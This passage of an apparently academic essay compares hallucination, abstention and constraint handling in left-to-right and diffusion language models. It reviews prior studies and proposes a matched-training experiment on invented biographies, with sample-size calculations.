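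A stated penalty for wrong answers should have a large effect on responses to questions about arbitrary facts. A guess at a stranger's birthday is right once in 365 attempts, so abstaining scores better if a wrong answer loses more than 1/364 of a point. If a fifth of the questions concern people missing from the training data, a model that can detect its own guesses could cut its error rate from 20% to zero without losing a right answer. In the open-rubric experiment, the models responded to such penalties, but not nearly enough.

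Moving a constraint later in the text tests control rather than hallucination. By the conditioning formula, a left-to-right model must account for the ending when it writes its first word, while a diffusion model can write the ending first. The constraint's position matters only if the early words limit which endings are possible. A model can add a required closing phrase to almost any text, so a test using one would probably show little difference between the two models.

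### Comparisons that change several things at once

Most of the existing evidence comes from models that differ in more than one respect:

| Comparison | What else differs |
|---|---|
| An assistant and its successor | Size, training data, post-training and length of reasoning, often all at once |
| LLaDA and LLaMA 3 | 2.3 trillion training tokens against 15 trillion |
| Dream and Qwen2.5 | Dream had another 580 billion tokens of training |
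| The two gpt-oss models | About 5.6 times the parameters but only 1.4 times the computation per token |
| Short and long answers | Long answers contain more obscure facts |

Dream's extra training was modest in size but may matter more than that suggests. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented biographies and then fine-tuned them on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models had lost much of the information they had stored about the original people and had stored almost none about the new ones. Dream's training was on a very different scale, but the result is a good reason to train both kinds of model from scratch.

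The choice of questions can also affect results more than the choice of model. In Dasu and colleagues' study of impossible programming requests, the request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the model 15%. Rates from two different sets of questions are therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

Researchers have studied the effect of answer length more carefully. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people. When they asked for 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were supported, and when they asked for 500, 90.5% were. They then looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time:

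- They put false details, such as a wrong birth date, into the first sentence, which cut its accuracy from 97% to 83%. The second sentence's accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the text after the first sentence was no less accurate overall.
- They had the model write 200 words about a career after 100 to 500 words on something else. The length of the earlier text made almost no difference.
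- They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% with the long sections and 88.3% with the short ones.

If the first half of each long section was as accurate as a short section, the second half was about 84% accurate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of reliable facts and then produces doubtful ones. This evidence suggests that most of the decline in accuracy with length comes from harder claims rather than compounding errors.

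The test of compounding was mild, because a wrong birth date does little to make a model get someone's career wrong. A wrong profession would be a harder test. Errors also clustered somewhat, with a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring facts. If 9% of facts are false, this means that about 18% are false right after a false one and 8% after a true one. In the recovery model, GPT-4o would then recover after about four out of five false facts, so the error rate would level off almost at once. This estimate covers one model on one kind of text.

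### Experiments that come close

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison on matched data in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They trained about 1,700 models from scratch on the same corpus, with 19 million to 2.1 billion parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary). A diffusion model that works on the whole text at once needed 12.8 times as much training computation as an autoregressive model to fit the text equally well. A diffusion model that works in blocks of four tokens, with a network split into two specialised parts, needed 3.0 times as much as the autoregressive model.

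This makes the first row of the table hard to test. At the largest budget they used for fitting, their fitted curves give a cross-entropy of about 2.4 per token for the autoregressive model and 2.8 for the full-text diffusion model. If the diffusion model then hallucinated more, the cause could be its poorer fit rather than the order in which it writes. Training it longer to close the gap would mean it had seen each fact more often. The test therefore needs two comparisons, one with equal data and one with equal fit.

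The estimated gap in computation also depends on how one measures the fit. The usual method averages over random orders of filling in the tokens. When Wang and colleagues scored the same models in the order the models normally generate text, the gap fell from 17.8 to 12.8 times. They also found that models with a better fit generally ranked higher on eight standard benchmarks. Their main results do not cover hallucination, abstention or constraints, and they trained each model only once.

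Repeated data complicates the comparison further. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) kept the network and the data the same and changed only the order in which the model learned to predict tokens. A diffusion model gets a newly masked version of a text on every pass, so each repetition gives it different tokens to predict. According to Wang and colleagues, this study and a similar one found that diffusion models eventually overtake autoregressive ones when both train on the same data many times. A diffusion model might therefore recall rare facts better because of how it trained, even if the order in which it writes made no difference.

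The much smaller *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* trained both kinds of model on 50 million tokens of children's stories. The autoregressive model peaked at 14,000 training steps and then began to overfit, while the diffusion model was still improving at 20,000, so stopping both at the same step favours one or the other. In samples of 1,000 stories per model, 3.3% of the autoregressive stories had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion stories. The author attributes this to the architecture, but the two models also had different temperatures and other sampling settings. This difference in variety could affect hallucination in free writing, since a model that keeps to a few familiar texts has fewer chances to invent something. Children's stories cannot test this, because they contain no facts to get wrong.

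Zucchet and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people, whose facts an experimenter can check. Each biography gave six attributes, and the tests used sentences that the training text had not used for that person. The models first learned how common each attribute was, then made no progress for a while, then learned facts about individuals. At that point they also became overconfident about people they had never seen, though less confident than about familiar ones. This fits the view that learning facts and inventing them happen together, and it suggests that a confidence threshold could at least partly separate learned facts from invented ones. The study did not include diffusion models or the option to abstain.

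### A feasible experiment

The best feasible experiment would combine the matched training of Wang and colleagues with invented biographies like those of Zucchet and colleagues. It would use a million invented people, divided into five equal groups. For each person in the first four groups, the training text would include 1, 5, 25 or 100 differently worded biographies, depending on the group. It would never mention the people in the fifth. The text would contain about 26 million biographies, or 2.6 billion tokens at 100 tokens each.

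*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* estimates 47.6 bits per person, so the 800,000 people in the text amount to 38 million bits. A network would need 19 million parameters to store them at 2 bits per parameter, or about 11 million at the higher bits-per-parameter estimate in *How much do language models memorize?*. Networks with 5, 19, 76 and 304 million parameters would therefore range from clearly too small to much larger than necessary. If missing facts cause the remaining errors, the curve should flatten somewhere in this range.

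At each size, the experimenter would train three models on the same text:

- an ordinary left-to-right model
- a right-to-left model, which changes the order but keeps exactly the same objective
- a masked diffusion model, which the experimenter would run in its usual order, strictly left to right, and with permission to revise

The diffusion model's weights stay the same across its three runs, so any difference in the results must come from how it generates text. The experimenter should also tune the learning rate separately for each kind of model. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* tried two learning rates for each setting and kept the better result, while Wang and colleagues used one configuration throughout.

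The training text would also contain questions about the people in it, 10% of them answered "I don't know" at random. The questions in the test would cover all five groups equally. For a network that has stored every fact, the explanations then give exact predictions, again ignoring lucky guesses:

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model that imitates the text | 72% | 10% | 18% |
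| After training that rewards only right answers | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| After training that also penalises errors | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The base model abstains on 10% of every group, the same rate as in the training text. These figures apply when the base model samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At a temperature of zero, it would nearly always answer.

Testing whether a model adjusts to different penalties requires some questions whose answers it can guess but not know for certain. The experimenter could have 60% of one university's graduates work for the same company, and omit the employer for some of the graduates. When asked where one of those graduates works, a model should name that company if a wrong answer loses one point and abstain if it loses three.

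In the test of length, the model would list the birthdays of 1, 5 or 20 people from the same group, in random order, so that later claims are as hard as earlier ones. But getting one birthday wrong gives the model no reason to get the next one wrong, so these lists favour the explanations that predict no rise in the error rate as answers get longer. The test should therefore also include linked facts, such as a person's employer and the city where that employer is based, so that one mistake can lead to another. Replacing a correct employer with a false one would show how often a wrong employer leads to a wrong city.

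A task involving train routes could test how well each architecture handles constraints. On an imaginary map of 100 cities, each city leads to exactly one other, and no two lead to the same one. The model must write a route with a given number of steps that ends in Cairo. Only one starting city works, and a left-to-right model has to name it first. If it can work back four steps internally, it will complete routes of up to four steps but only about 1% of longer ones, by guessing the start. A diffusion model can put Cairo in the last position and fill in the route backwards. With 99% accuracy per step, it would complete 92% of 8-step routes and 72% of 32-step ones.

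The test routes have to combine lengths and destinations that did not occur together in training, or the model could recall the starting city. Two controls would show whether the order of writing is the obstacle. If it is, a left-to-right model allowed to draft the route backwards first should do about as well as the diffusion model, and a right-to-left model should do well with a fixed ending but poorly with a fixed beginning.

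### How many questions, and how many training runs?

In the comparison by Guo and Tan, 92.54% of Dream's answers to short questions were wrong, against 89.06% of Qwen2.5's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each model has to answer about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions. Here that comes to about 1,080. Dream abstained on 27% of its questions, so the test would need about 1,480 questions to get that many answers from it. Guo and Tan asked 5,000, so their gap is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. The doubt about it comes from Dream's extra training.

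Confirming a prediction of no difference takes more questions. If both models are wrong on about 20% of all questions, each must answer about 3,100 to bring the margin of error on the difference down to 2 percentage points either way. The experimenter can generate as many questions as needed from invented biographies and check the answers with a simple program.

Results also vary by chance between training runs of the same model with different random starting points. Suppose the rates from such runs have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Detecting a gap of 3.5 points would then take about seven runs of each kind. Three kinds of model at four sizes, with seven runs each, make 84 runs. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, these would take only about a third more computation than a single run at the largest budget Wang and colleagues used for their curves.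 Training the diffusion models until they fit equally well could multiply their share of the computation by ten or more, but this would still be a small project for a well-funded laboratory.

### What would count against each position

LeCun accepts that training can lower the error rate per token, so a low rate would not refute him. Stronger evidence against him would be a left-to-right model that is wrong no more often on its 20th claim than on its first, even when the facts are linked, and that does not improve when it is allowed to revise. If errors become more frequent later in the answer and revision removes the increase, that would be good evidence that errors compound. The routes test his claim about control separately, and he could be right about only one of compounding errors and control.

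Kalai and colleagues accept that an architecture can add errors, so a diffusion model that does worse would not contradict their account. It would count against their account if a base model fitted the text closely and still invented far fewer answers than the predicted 18% of all questions. Because their theorem is proved, such a result would mean that one of its assumptions fails in practice. A difference of one or two percentage points would not be enough, because Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effect varies between types of model.

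Their claim about grading would fail if a training penalty did not reduce errors, or did so only by making the model abstain indiscriminately. For example, a model's wrong answers might fall from 20% to 10% of all questions while its right answers fell from 80% to 40%. A fifth of the answers it gave would still be wrong, so it would be no better at choosing which questions to answer. Detecting this requires questions with known answers. Dasu and colleagues included 91 solvable programming tasks for the same reason, and found only one wrongful refusal in 1,547 responses.

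The case for scale would be weaker if results on people missing from the training text stayed flat from 19 to 304 million parameters, with no improvement in abstention. A supporter could fairly object that models of this size are too small to learn to detect when they lack an answer. Testing that objection would take much larger models from a single family, trained on the same invented people mixed into ordinary text, and only a few laboratories could afford to train them.
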